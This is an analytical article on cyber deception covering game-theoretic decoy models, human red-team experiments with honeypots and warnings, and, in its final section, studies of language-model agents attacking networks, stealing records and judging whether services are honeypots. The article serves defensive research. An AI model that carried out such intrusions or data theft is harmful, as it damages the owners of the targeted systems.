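In other examples, the defender lies outright. A defender who finds patrols expensive makes a lasting investment but announces patrols, which deters the attacker. If the attacker can later see what the defender did, the lie works for only one of the game's two periods. Otherwise, it can work for both. Zhuang and colleagues found such equilibria much rarer than deception is in practice, and they suspect this is partly due to unrealistic assumptions, such as common knowledge and full rationality.

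In the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, the attacker sees every allocation and the defender makes no announcements, so the defender can mislead the attacker only by putting resources in the wrong place.

### The rules

The game starts with a random draw of the real asset from the candidates, using probabilities that both players know. At each step, the attacker moves along the map while the defender allocates resources to one of the candidates. The game ends when the attacker reaches any candidate or runs out of time. In the numerical example, the defender gains 1 for each allocation to the real asset and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it. If the attacker reaches a decoy, the defender keeps what it has gained.

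After each allocation, the attacker updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the defender's strategy to calculate the likelihoods. The attacker's moves don't enter the update because they carry no information about which asset is real. But they do affect where the defender allocates next, and therefore what the attacker observes.

### Two assets on a four-by-four grid

Pan and colleagues solve a game on a four-by-four grid with two candidates. The prior is 20% for Asset 0 and 80% for Asset 1. The attacker starts six steps from Asset 0 and four steps from Asset 1, and has ten steps to reach one of them.

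If Asset 0 is real, the defender's first allocation goes to it 71% of the time. If Asset 1 is real, the first allocation still goes to Asset 0 16% of the time. Over 1,000 games, this gives:

| | First allocation to Asset 0 | First allocation to Asset 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 is real | 142 | 58 |
| Asset 1 is real | 128 | 672 |
| Attacker's posterior for Asset 0 | 53% | 8% |

A single allocation to Asset 0 therefore raises the attacker's belief in it from 20% to about 53%. The defender then keeps allocating to Asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the attacker learns nothing more before it reaches a junction after three steps. Asset 1 is now one step away and Asset 0 is three. The defender's payoffs for the whole game are:

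| Attacker's choice at the junction | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real | Average at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Asset 0 | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Go to Asset 1 | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The −19, for example, comes from six useful allocations and the loss of 25. If b is the attacker's belief in Asset 0, the two choices have the same average payoff when

−19b + (1 − b) = 4b − 25(1 − b), that is, b = 26/49, or about 53%.

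This is also the best belief for the defender at the junction. Below 53%, the attacker goes to Asset 1 and the defender's average payoff rises with b; above it, the attacker goes to Asset 0 and the payoff falls. Even at 50%, where the attacker is most uncertain, the defender would get −10.5, compared with −9.6 at 53%.

The defender can't raise the attacker's posterior to 53% in every game, because the average posterior has to equal the prior of 20%. In the other 73% of games, the first allocation goes to Asset 1 and the posterior falls to 8%.

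Pan and colleagues concentrate on the 53%, but their payoffs may also explain the 8%. Suppose Asset 0 is real and the defender has been hiding this by allocating to Asset 1. Just before the attacker reaches Asset 1, the defender would like to switch to Asset 0 and gain 1. A suspicious attacker could step aside, see the switch and go to Asset 0, leaving the defender with −22. If there is no switch, Asset 1 is real, and the detour gives the defender two extra allocations and a payoff of −19 instead of −21. When the attacker's belief that Asset 0 is real is 8%, going straight on and stepping aside both give the defender −19.24 on average. Weighting the two branches by how often they occur reproduces the equilibrium value that Pan and colleagues report, −16.68.

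### The linear program

The attacker's belief depends on the defender's earlier choices, and the value of that belief to the defender depends on the defender's later choices. A direct formulation therefore multiplies unknown probabilities together, which a linear program doesn't allow.

Pan and colleagues avoid this by replacing each product with a single variable. A history h is everything both players have seen so far. For given attacker moves, z(θ, h, v) is the joint probability that asset θ is real, the game reaches history h and the defender then allocates to asset v. In the first step, the four values of z are 0.142, 0.058, 0.128 and 0.672, which are the counts in the first table divided by 1,000. The first two must add up to the prior of 0.2 and the other two to 0.8. After an allocation to Asset 0, the next values must add up to 0.142 if Asset 0 is real and to 0.128 if Asset 1 is real.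 All these constraints are linear.

The program maximises ℓ at the start of the game, subject to one further constraint for every history h and every attacker move u:

ℓ(h) ≤ Σ reward × z(θ, h, v) + Σ ℓ(h′).

The first sum is over assets θ and allocations v, and the second is over the histories h′ that can follow move u. ℓ(h) is the defender's worst-case payoff from history h onward, weighted by the probability of reaching h. Once a computer has solved the program, division gives the defender's strategy and the attacker's belief. If Asset 0 is real, the defender allocates to it with probability 0.142/0.2 = 0.71. The attacker's posterior is 0.142/0.270 = 0.53.

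Pibil and colleagues used the same kind of variable in the honeypot selection game. Here it also works for an attack with many steps, in which the attacker's moves influence the defender's later allocations.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. In this game, the dual gives the attacker's strategy. Its main variables are the probabilities of the attacker's moves after each history, and they don't depend on which asset is real because the attacker doesn't know. The defender's program finds the highest average payoff the defender can guarantee, and the dual finds the lowest average payoff the attacker can hold the defender to. These two values are equal, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

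The programs grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. With two assets and up to four moves, each step can multiply the number of histories by eight, so ten steps could produce more than a billion histories. For a fixed number of steps, their size grows only polynomially with the number of assets and positions. In a related class of games, *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) replaces the full history with the current step and the uninformed player's belief, which takes much less memory. *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies* (2020) does something similar for games where both players have secrets.

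### How much the defender gains

If the attacker knew which asset was real, it would take the shortest path there, and the defender would put all its resources on that asset. The defender would then get 0.2 × (−19) + 0.8 × (−21) = −20.6. The equilibrium value of −16.68 is 3.92 higher, an improvement of 19%.

Pan and colleagues attribute this gain to the defender manipulating the attacker's belief. But the comparison measures the value of keeping the secret, and a much simpler strategy can also keep it. The table shows the defender's payoff if the attacker knows the defender's rule and responds as well as possible. The first and last payoffs come from the paper, and the others follow from its assumptions.

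| Defender's rule | Attacker's belief in Asset 0 | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect the real asset | 0% or 100% | −20.6 |
| Always protect the decoy | 0% or 100% | −25 |
| Always protect Asset 0 | 20% | −19.2 |
| Choose at random in each step | 20% | −18 |
| Always protect Asset 1 | 20% | −16.8 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 8% or 53% at first | −16.68 |

A defender who always protects Asset 1 gets within 0.12 of the equilibrium value, so almost all of the gain comes from not revealing which asset is real. This is close to Powell's pooling result, although here the defender protects only the decoy when Asset 0 is real. The equilibrium's randomisation could matter more on other maps, but Pan and colleagues report results for only one.

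They also checked the equilibrium by changing one player's strategy at a time. The equilibrium defender got −8.32 against an attacker who moved at random and −0.85 against one who went straight to Asset 0. An attacker who went straight to Asset 1 did as well as one who played the equilibrium strategy, leaving the defender with −16.68. But a defender who expected this could safely protect the real asset every time and get −16.

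Changing the defender's strategy made little difference while the attacker played its equilibrium strategy. The defender got −16.88 by always protecting the decoy, −16.85 by allocating at random, and −16.68 by always protecting the real asset.

An honest defender gets the equilibrium value here because a player randomises only between options that are equally good against the opponent's strategy. The equilibrium defender sometimes protects the real asset and sometimes the decoy, so both must be equally good at that point against this attacker. But the attacker chose its strategy for a defender who bluffs. If it learned that the defender was always honest, it would follow the first allocation to the real asset, and the defender's payoff would fall to −20.6.

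### Purposeful deception

Pan and colleagues use "purposeful deception" to mean deception that arises in equilibrium because it improves the defender's payoff. They contrast it with "deception for the sake of deception", their term for methods that maximise a separate deception score.

*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) scores two kinds of deception, exaggeration and ambiguity, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A team exaggerates when it allocates resources as if it were pursuing a decoy goal, and is ambiguous when it keeps its behaviour similar to what an observer would expect for each possible goal.

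The grid example shows what can go wrong with such scores. Always protecting the decoy is the extreme form of exaggeration. An attacker who assumes the defender is protecting the real asset goes to the decoy, and the defender loses nothing. But an attacker who knows the rule learns from the first allocation which asset is real, and that asset is completely unprotected when the attacker reaches it.

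Ambiguity has a different problem, because a score based only on the attacker's uncertainty can rank rules equally even when they give the defender different payoffs. Always protecting Asset 0, always protecting Asset 1 and choosing at random all leave the attacker's belief at 20%, but the defender's payoffs are −19.2, −16.8 and −18 respectively. An uncertainty score may still be useful to a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, which are needed to find the equilibrium.

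### Deceptive path planning

In deceptive path planning, the attacker moves towards one of several goals while hiding which one it wants. According to *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), Masters and Sardina were the first to formalise this as a path planning problem, where the aim is to delay the moment an observer recognises the goal.

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, model the problem as a Bayesian game with two possible goals. After each of the attacker's moves, the defender allocates resources to one goal. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal when it arrives, so it must weigh the benefit of a misleading detour against the extra time the detour gives the defender.

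In equilibrium, the defender allocates to the likelier goal with a probability equal to the attacker's new progress towards that goal divided by the length of the move. For example, if a move of length 2 brings the attacker 1 closer to that goal than it has ever been, the probability is 50%. An attacker who really wants the likelier goal then faces the same average amount of resources on every route that avoids the other goal. That amount equals the attacker's starting distance from the likelier goal.

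Such an attacker loses nothing by taking a detour, so it can help hide attackers who want the other goal. Suppose the prior is 60% for the likelier goal and 40% for the other. Out of 100 attackers, the 40 who want the less likely goal all take the shared route. Of the other 60, 20 turn off early towards their goal and 40 stay on the shared route for longer. The defender therefore believes that an attacker still on the shared route is equally likely to want either goal, which makes it indifferent between the two.

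In an example on a ten-by-ten grid, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units on the real goal, compared with 11 for a defender who assumed that the attacker was heading efficiently for its goal. Rostobaya and colleagues also tested larger grids with randomly placed obstacles. The attacker did best with the equilibrium strategy, worse with ambiguous paths, and worst with exaggerated ones. On a grid without obstacles, the less sophisticated defender did as well as the equilibrium one because it made the same choices.

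Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, also criticise methods that only try to confuse the observer. Their observer can block or lengthen routes, and their planner chooses paths that reveal little that would help the observer decide where to intervene. When interventions came during the critical part of the journey, these paths were shorter than those produced by earlier deceptive methods or by planning for the worst case.

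In these path planning games, the player with the secret controls everything the observer learns from. In the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, the attacker's route also affects what the defender does next. Pan and colleagues' method also allows any number of candidates, whereas Rostobaya and colleagues' method allows only two. But Rostobaya and colleagues construct the equilibrium directly from paths on the map, so their method can handle games with no time limit, for which a tree of all possible histories would be infinite.

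### If the defender misjudges the attacker's prior

Pan and colleagues assume that both players share the prior, but the defender doesn't need one because it knows which asset is real. To choose its strategy, it only needs to know the attacker's prior, and it can solve the linear program for any prior the attacker has. It can also track the attacker's belief as the game goes on, since both players see every allocation. *Slow persuasion* (2019) uses the same fact to solve a game in which the two sides start with different priors.

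The difficulty is that the defender may guess the attacker's prior wrongly. Suppose it plans for a prior of 20% for Asset 0, and the attacker knows the resulting strategy but actually starts from 10% or 30%. The published payoffs, together with the detour described above, give these results:

| Attacker's prior for Asset 0 | Posterior after an allocation to Asset 0 | Choice at the junction | Defender's payoff if Asset 0 is real | Defender's payoff if Asset 1 is real |
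|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | Asset 1 | 3.1 | −21.6 |
| 30% | 66% | Asset 0 | −19.9 | −15.9 |

An error of ten percentage points is enough to make an otherwise indifferent attacker prefer one option at the junction. If Asset 0 is real, the defender's payoff differs by 23 points between the two attackers.

The defender's average payoff over both assets doesn't change. If Asset 0 is real in 20% of games, the defender gets −16.68 against either attacker, because its strategy guarantees at least that much whatever the attacker believes. This guarantee is much more useful to an organisation that protects many sites, with real assets in those proportions, than to a defender with a single site, who knows which asset is real and may face only one attack.

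A defender who knew about the attacker's mistake could also exploit it. An attacker who starts from 10% and expects the usual bluffs goes to Asset 1 whatever it sees. The defender could therefore protect the real asset every time and raise its average payoff to −16.

A change in a prior that both players know has a more gradual effect. *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change* (Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel, 2012) proves that small changes in the shared prior cause only small changes in the value of a zero-sum Bayesian game. In the grid example, the value would be about −18.8 with a shared prior of 10% and −14.5 with one of 30%. The best strategy changes much more sharply. When Asset 1 is real, the defender should make its first allocation to Asset 0 2% of the time with a prior of 10%, but 33% of the time with one of 30%.

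## Human attackers told and not told about decoys

In the models, a small change in the attacker's prior can reverse its decision. Researchers have tried to change human attackers' priors by telling some of them, but not others, that they might face deception.

Ferguson-Walter describes a pilot in which the same three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the exploits. When an exploit failed, the team blamed its typing or its tools. The second time, the team knew about the decoys but still couldn't tell them from real machines. It avoided the vulnerable-looking Windows XP machines, some of which were real.

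For the third attack, the researchers removed the decoys but told the team that decoys were present. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys and never concluded that there were none. For the fourth attack, the team received the decoy system's user guide and then avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods.

The third attack comes close to isolating the effect of a prior, but the three people involved had already fallen for decoys on the same network, and there was no control group.

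### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested the same idea with 139 professional red teamers, each working alone for a day on a copy of the same simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses 123 of them. Every network had 50 real machines. Some also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines, but every exploit against them failed. About half the participants, some with decoys and some without, read one extra sentence: "There may be deception on the network."

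| | No decoys, not warned | No decoys, warned | Decoys, not warned | Decoys, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants who stole valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Decoys targeted with Metasploit, average | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
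| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

EternalBlue is an attack on Windows file sharing, and Metasploit is a common tool for launching attacks.

The decoys clearly hindered the attackers. Participants who faced them reported far fewer successful exploits, sent 25% less data to real machines and typed 17% fewer keystrokes. All of them set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply correlations of about 0.2 for these measures, usually considered small.

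In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found a similar effect with deception inside individual machines. The deception stopped many participants from completing their task and left them more confused and surprised, but none had been warned.

When decoys are present, the effect of a warning is harder to interpret. Warned participants targeted twice as many decoys with Metasploit as unwarned participants did, and set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes instead of 21. Some seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one complained of wasting a lot of time on it. But only half as many warned participants tried to log in to a decoy. These differences correspond to correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4.

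Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the missing logins as lost progress, but the attackers could equally have been cautious, as the threshold model predicts for an attacker with a higher prior. If so, the warning would help a defender who wants early alarms but not one who wants to watch intruders at work inside a honeypot.

The study's main conclusion is that decoys and a warning together have the greatest effect, but this rests largely on comparisons with the group that had neither. Comparing the two decoy groups, only one of which was warned, shows the effect of the warning itself, and these groups reported similar numbers of successful exploits.

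The warning didn't help people recognise decoys either. Warned participants misidentified 45% more machines than unwarned participants who also faced decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." In *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, Ferguson-Walter (2020) separately analysed the participants' written reports and counted the most signs of cognitive bias in the group with both decoys and a warning, and the fewest in the group with neither.

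### When the warning was false

The group that was warned but had no decoys should show the effect of a higher prior alone. It reported fewer successful exploits than the unwarned group (4.8 against 8.4), and a smaller share of its members stole files. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two. With groups of 28 and 35 people, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

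Participants' written comments are the clearest evidence. One reported that the network was "filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on dead ends. Another attributed a day without a working exploit to "successful deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy. A real network has odd settings and half-broken machines that a suspicious attacker can mistake for decoys, as the pilot team did.

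It is also unclear whether the warning changed the prior at all. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues asked participants at the end of the day whether they believed there had been deception, and scored the answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The presence of decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60. The warning raised it only from 2.58 to 3.21, which could be due to chance (p = 0.125, from about 65 people). By then participants had spent a day gathering evidence, so their answers were closer to a posterior than a prior. Ferguson-Walter later called the warning too vague, because people could interpret "deception" in many ways.

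The Tularosa study established reduced progress only for participants who were told of possible deception and also faced decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study that gives AI agents information about honeypots, overstates this result by reporting it for participants who were merely told of possible deception. *Rouxii* also cites a questionnaire study of 47 people in which deception reduced the chance of finding a true security risk by about 22%.

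### Limits of the study

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested many measures and did not report most of the non-significant results, so some of the significant ones may be due to chance. Some of their numbers also look wrong. For example, they report a p-value of 0.0034 for the finding that fewer people used a stolen administrator account in the group with decoys and a warning than in the group with neither, but their test statistic gives 0.034.

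They also report that 710 commands, or 52% of those that named a machine, were aimed at decoys. But they say the 60 people with decoys averaged 23 commands each that named a real machine. That comes to about 1,370, and 710 is 52% of that. Either the 23 includes commands aimed at decoys, or decoys drew only about a third of the commands that named a machine. A third would fit the network traffic, 35% of which went to decoys.

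The decoys doubled the number of machines, so some of the delay would have occurred with any 50 extra targets. Participants had one day, but more than half said their usual engagements last a week or longer. No defender responded to them, and getting caught had no consequences, which probably made them less cautious than real intruders.

### False warnings and Bayesian persuasion

In the Insider Attack Game, described in *Adaptive Cyber Deception* by Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, players see the exact probability that a computer is monitored, whereas the Tularosa warning gave no probability. The game has no decoys, but players lose points for attacking a monitored computer, just as they would for attacking a honeypot.

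The player acts as a company employee trying to steal data from one of six computers. Two security analysts each monitor one computer. The player picks a computer after seeing its reward, penalty and probability of being monitored. The game may then display a warning that the computer is monitored, which can be false. The player then either attacks or withdraws for zero points.

The rule for false warnings comes from Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to what it will reveal, as the sender does in Min and Ederer's model. Here the defender wants to send as many false warnings as it can while the attacker still believes them.

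Suppose an attacker gains 5 from an unmonitored computer and loses 5 on a monitored one, so its attack threshold is 50%. A third of computers are monitored. The table shows 300 attempts by an attacker who knows the rule and withdraws when indifferent:

| Computers that get a warning | True warnings | False warnings | Attacks on unmonitored computers | Attacks on monitored computers | Attacker's average payoff |
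|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 1.67 |
| Monitored ones only | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Monitored ones and half of the rest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.67 |
| All | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1.67 |

In the third row, half of the warnings are true, so a warning raises the attacker's belief from 33% to exactly 50%. Attacking is then worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing. The false warnings protect 100 unmonitored computers. If the defender sent any more false warnings, the belief would fall below 50% and the attacker would ignore every warning.

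In general, if z is the probability that a computer is monitored, and G and L are the attacker's gain and loss, the defender should send false warnings on a share zL/((1 − z)G) of the unmonitored computers. *Design of Dynamic and Personalized Deception* (Gonzalez, 2019) describes a simpler game with two boxes, one protected, in which players win 100 or lose 50. Under the formula, the unprotected box should again get a false warning half the time, but now two thirds of the warnings have to be true, because the player has more to gain than to lose.

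### How people responded to the warnings

One hundred people played the Insider Attack Game for 100 turns each. According to the theory, they should have attacked only when there was no warning, which was on a third of turns. But they attacked on almost 80% of all turns, and on more than 70% of turns with a warning.

Attacking after a warning was worth zero on average, so players who didn't mind risk lost nothing by it, though Cranford and colleagues treat it as a departure from rationality. The result mainly shows how much the scheme depends on attackers withdrawing when they are indifferent. In the example, the defender could send false warnings on 40% of unmonitored computers instead of 50%. An attack after a warning would then lose 0.56 on average, and only 20 more computers in 300 would be left without a warning.

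Experiments suggest that sending fewer warnings can help. Gonzalez reports that three schemes that warned less often and left some monitored computers without a warning worked better against people than the original scheme. If warnings are too rare, though, the attacks on computers without them outweigh the benefit.

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' choices with instance-based learning, a model in which people decide by recalling similar past situations. It estimates the value of attacking as a weighted average of remembered outcomes, with more weight on recent and frequent ones, and predicts an attack if the estimate is above zero.

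Suppose a memory's weight is one divided by the square root of its age in turns. A player who won 5 points on the last turn and lost 5 four turns ago gives these memories weights of 1 and 0.5. The estimate is (5 − 2.5)/1.5, or about 1.7, so the player attacks. If the win and loss were swapped, the estimate would be about −1.7 and the player would withdraw. A Bayesian who assumed a fixed rate of false warnings would treat both histories alike.

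The model stores what the player expected as well as what happened. A player who expects to win 3 but loses 5 remembers both, and with equal weight they average −1 instead of −5. This produces confirmation bias, because the earlier expectation of winning still raises the player's estimate after the loss. In 1,000 simulated games, the model's attack rates were typically within about four percentage points of the players'.

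### Rebuilding trust in the warnings

If people attack because they remember calling a bluff, a run of true warnings should make them more careful. Cranford and colleagues tested this on 99 people recruited online. After every ten turns, their algorithm estimated how likely the player was to attack after a warning and determined whether the next ten turns would contain only true warnings.

Suppose a player attacks after 70% of warnings. Leaving out the false warnings for ten turns allows about one extra attack. If 80 turns remain after that, the algorithm's calculation favors leaving them out if the predicted attack rate falls by at least 3.75 percentage points. With ten turns left, the predicted rate would have to fall by 30 points, so the algorithm chooses true warnings less often towards the end.

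The method reduced attacks, but it improved the defender's score only slightly because it also sent fewer warnings. About 56% of players behaved much as the model predicted. The other 44% attacked on at least 95% of turns, even though the algorithm gave them almost nothing but true warnings and attacking after a true warning always loses points. Almost a quarter of this group said they ignored the warnings.

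This is better evidence against the rational attacker than the first experiment, where attacking cost nothing on average. But the stakes were low. Players earned one cent per point, so with the payoffs in the example, obeying true warnings throughout the game would have earned them only about $1.70 more than always attacking. Ignoring the warnings still earned money on average because most computers were unmonitored. Cranford and colleagues suggest that a defender facing such players should change which computers it monitors, so that ignoring the warnings is no longer profitable.

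### A honey-patch that nobody noticed

*Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers who had no particular reason to expect deception. The study used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which participants break into a program to read a secret string called a flag. Some programs had a honey-patch, a security fix that silently redirects the attacker to a decoy copy with a fake flag instead of blocking the attack.

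Eighteen people experienced in finding and exploiting software flaws each tried up to three programs. With no defence, they captured the real flag in 13 of 17 attempts. With Snort, a filter that looks for known attack patterns, they captured it in 11 of 16. With the honey-patch, they never captured it in 18 attempts, and in 12 of those they took the fake one. None of the 12 realised the flag was fake until the researchers told them, and only one then escaped the decoy.

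Bhambri and colleagues also modelled the contest as a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), in which each state records how many real and fake flags the attacker holds. An expert first guessed the probabilities of moving between states, and the researchers then replaced these guesses with estimates from the experiment. This raised the recommended chance of honey-patching the first program only from 46% to 50%. It also slightly lowered the defender's expected payoff in the early stages, so the expert's model had been too optimistic.

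The experiment is better evidence for the honey-patch than for the game. The game's attacker can choose any program and knows when it has taken a fake flag, whereas the participants worked through the programs in a fixed order and didn't know which flags were fake. The fitted probabilities also don't match the published results. The fitted chance of capturing the second program's real flag without a honey-patch is 43%, but participants succeeded in four of six attempts with no defence, or six of eleven counting attempts against Snort.

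Capture-the-flag exercises rarely measure what participants are thinking, a more general weakness that the Tularosa researchers discuss in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019). Participants in this exercise also knew that each program contained a flaw for them to find, so a successful exploit gave them little reason for suspicion.

### Attackers who had already broken in

Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021), in *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, observed real intruders. In the paper's model, an attacker who has logged in to a system thinks there is a 10% chance that the defender is deceptive. A deceptive defender can carry out a command, block it or reply with an insult that might provoke the attacker into revealing something. An ordinary defender can only carry out the command or block it. In equilibrium, the attacker always attacks, the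 deceptive defender chooses each response a third of the time and the ordinary defender always blocks the command.

By Bayes' rule, a blocked command should lower this attacker's estimate of the chance that the system is a honeypot from 10% to 0.033/(0.033 + 0.9), or 3.6%, because an ordinary defender is more likely than a honeypot to block commands. A command that works should make the attacker certain that the system is a honeypot, since an ordinary defender would never allow it.

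Schneider and colleagues set up three honeypots and leaked their passwords online to attract people instead of automated attacks. One followed the equilibrium, another used response rates from earlier research, and the third executed every command.

| Honeypot | Sessions | Median length in seconds | Sessions with no commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium responses | 14 | 119 | 7% |
| Rates from earlier research | 67 | 170 | 22% |
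| Obeyed every command | 149 | 235 | 34% |

The obedient honeypot kept intruders longest, although in the model its first response would have revealed it as a honeypot. In 29% of sessions, the intruder logged in and did nothing, which also cannot happen in the model. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these intruders may have been more suspicious than those in the model, or just curious whether the password worked.

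They admit that the experiment didn't produce clean results. The equilibrium honeypot started more than two months after the others and recorded only 14 sessions. Sessions also can't be counted as separate people, since nine on the second honeypot probably came from one person, who tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, then to wipe the system, and later to protect it with a firewall. This person usually repeated a command after the honeypot blocked it or responded with an insult, and seemed to blame the network settings rather than suspect a trap.

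### Which Bayesian assumptions hold up

The experiments support the idea that attackers' beliefs about deception affect what they do. They also support treating unawareness as a separate case. The pilot team and the intruder with the mining software saw many failures that a decoy would have explained, but they looked for the cause in their tools or the network.

The assumption that attackers combine base rates with new evidence correctly has less support. In the Insider Attack Game, the screen showed the probability of monitoring when players chose a computer, but Cranford and colleagues found that players seemed to consider only the warning when deciding whether to go ahead with the attack. This did them little harm, because the defender had spread its monitoring so that all the computers were equally attractive on average. The same habit would hurt attackers on a network where some kinds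 of machine are much more likely to be decoys than others.

A stable attack threshold looks even less realistic. In the learning model, a player can attack after one warning and withdraw after an identical one because of a loss in between. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* found that people facing disguised machines tended to prefer safer options, and such attackers would withdraw at a lower probability of a decoy than G/(G + L). Quantal models allow for mistakes, but in their basic form the chance of a mistake depends only on the current payoffs, not on whether the attacker's last attack succeeded.

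## Language-model attackers told and not told about honeypots

A language-model agent attacks by choosing a command, reading what the target returns and choosing the next one. Researchers can run the same agent many times on identical networks, which is hard to do with professional red teamers. Between runs, they can change only the decoys or only what they tell the agent about them.

### What decoys add to ordinary hardening

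*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) changed the decoys. The agents had to steal records from a small web service, where a debugging page leaked the real access key. In an exploratory test, Ghifiardi put decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key. An agent running a 9.7-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading ones, never opened them. It read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. The test had only one run with each of two sets of decoys, but it shows how a decoy can fail without arousing suspicion. The agent had already found a way in, so it never had to judge whether the decoys were real.

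Agents without an easy way in may behave differently. In an early test in *Perry* (2025), an agent stole data in only 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. When decoys were present, it directed about 90% of its commands at them.

For the main study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with a model of 4 billion parameters:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the agent off |
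|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that closing the leak prevented successful attacks and that the decoy added detection. But once the leak was closed, the decoy had no successful attacks left to prevent. A fairer test would include a second weakness that the defender had missed, since cutting the agent off at the first might protect the second. The instructions also told the agents where to look, so the 19 sessions don't show how often an agent would find the bait on its own.

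In a separate test on a cloud server, an alert from a real honeypot led the defence to block the attacker within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

In another test, though, a legitimate agent that already had a valid key fetched the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. Honeypots depend on the assumption that legitimate users never touch them. Suppose 1% of a service's clients are attackers and 95% of those take the bait. If even 1% of the legitimate clients take it too, about half of the clients the defence cuts off will be legitimate.

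### Priors, likelihoods and the 97%

Cordeiro and colleagues ran three open-weight models as agents on eleven small network layouts containing honeypots, real services or both. They told only some of the agents how to interpret signs of known honeypots. Both groups had the same tools and encountered the same signs, and at least one sign appeared in over 99% of cases. The uninformed agents correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%), and the informed agents identified 979 (97%).

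The information could have worked by raising the agents' prior or by improving their likelihoods. An agent with a higher prior but no better understanding of the signs would call more systems honeypots, including real ones. An agent with better likelihoods would be better at telling them apart. The rate of false alarms on real systems is therefore the way to separate the two explanations, but the only real service in the experiment was SSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely:

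| | Uninformed agents | Informed agents |
|---|---|---|
| SSH honeypots correctly identified | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Real SSH services wrongly called honeypots | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The informed agents found more honeypots and raised fewer false alarms, which a higher prior alone can't explain. For SSH, the information seems to have worked mainly by changing the agents' likelihoods. However, the numbers are small, and with one false alarm in 142, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%.

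The reliability of the agent's verdict also depends on how common honeypots are. If 20% of SSH services are honeypots, an informed agent that calls a service a honeypot is right about 97% of the time, and an uninformed agent about 78%. If only 1% are honeypots, these figures fall to 58% and 12%.

The other 864 honeypots imitated services on industrial equipment, and the experiment included no real equipment of that kind. An agent that labelled every industrial service it found as a honeypot would have scored 100% on them. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no false-alarm rate for these services. Correct identifications of these honeypots rose from 91 to 838, which accounts for about 95% of the overall improvement. The experiment therefore can't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion as the cause of most of the rise from 19% to 97%.

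Even the uninformed agents had to label each service as real, absent or a honeypot, so their instructions already mentioned honeypots. The 19% therefore does not describe attackers who have never thought of decoys.

### A warning without an explanation

A smaller comparison in the same study comes closer to changing only the prior. After each run, Cordeiro and colleagues asked the agent what it would do next, then told it that honeypots were present and asked again. The agent had the same evidence both times. The warning led uninformed agents to avoid 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, and informed agents to avoid 40%.

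A warning should have more effect on an agent that can interpret the signs, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihoods. But the informed agents started with fewer planned attacks, so the two percentages refer to different sets of targets. The percentages also combine real services with honeypots, some of which the agents had already recognised, so they don't show whether the warning improved the agents' decisions.

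Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, repeated the Tularosa study with AI agents in place of the human red teamers. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reports in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that telling the agents about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. Decoys can still be useful after a warning. In the RedHerring tests on software code, agents that knew about possible decoys wasted much of their effort on them.

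### Suspecting a trap and attacking anyway

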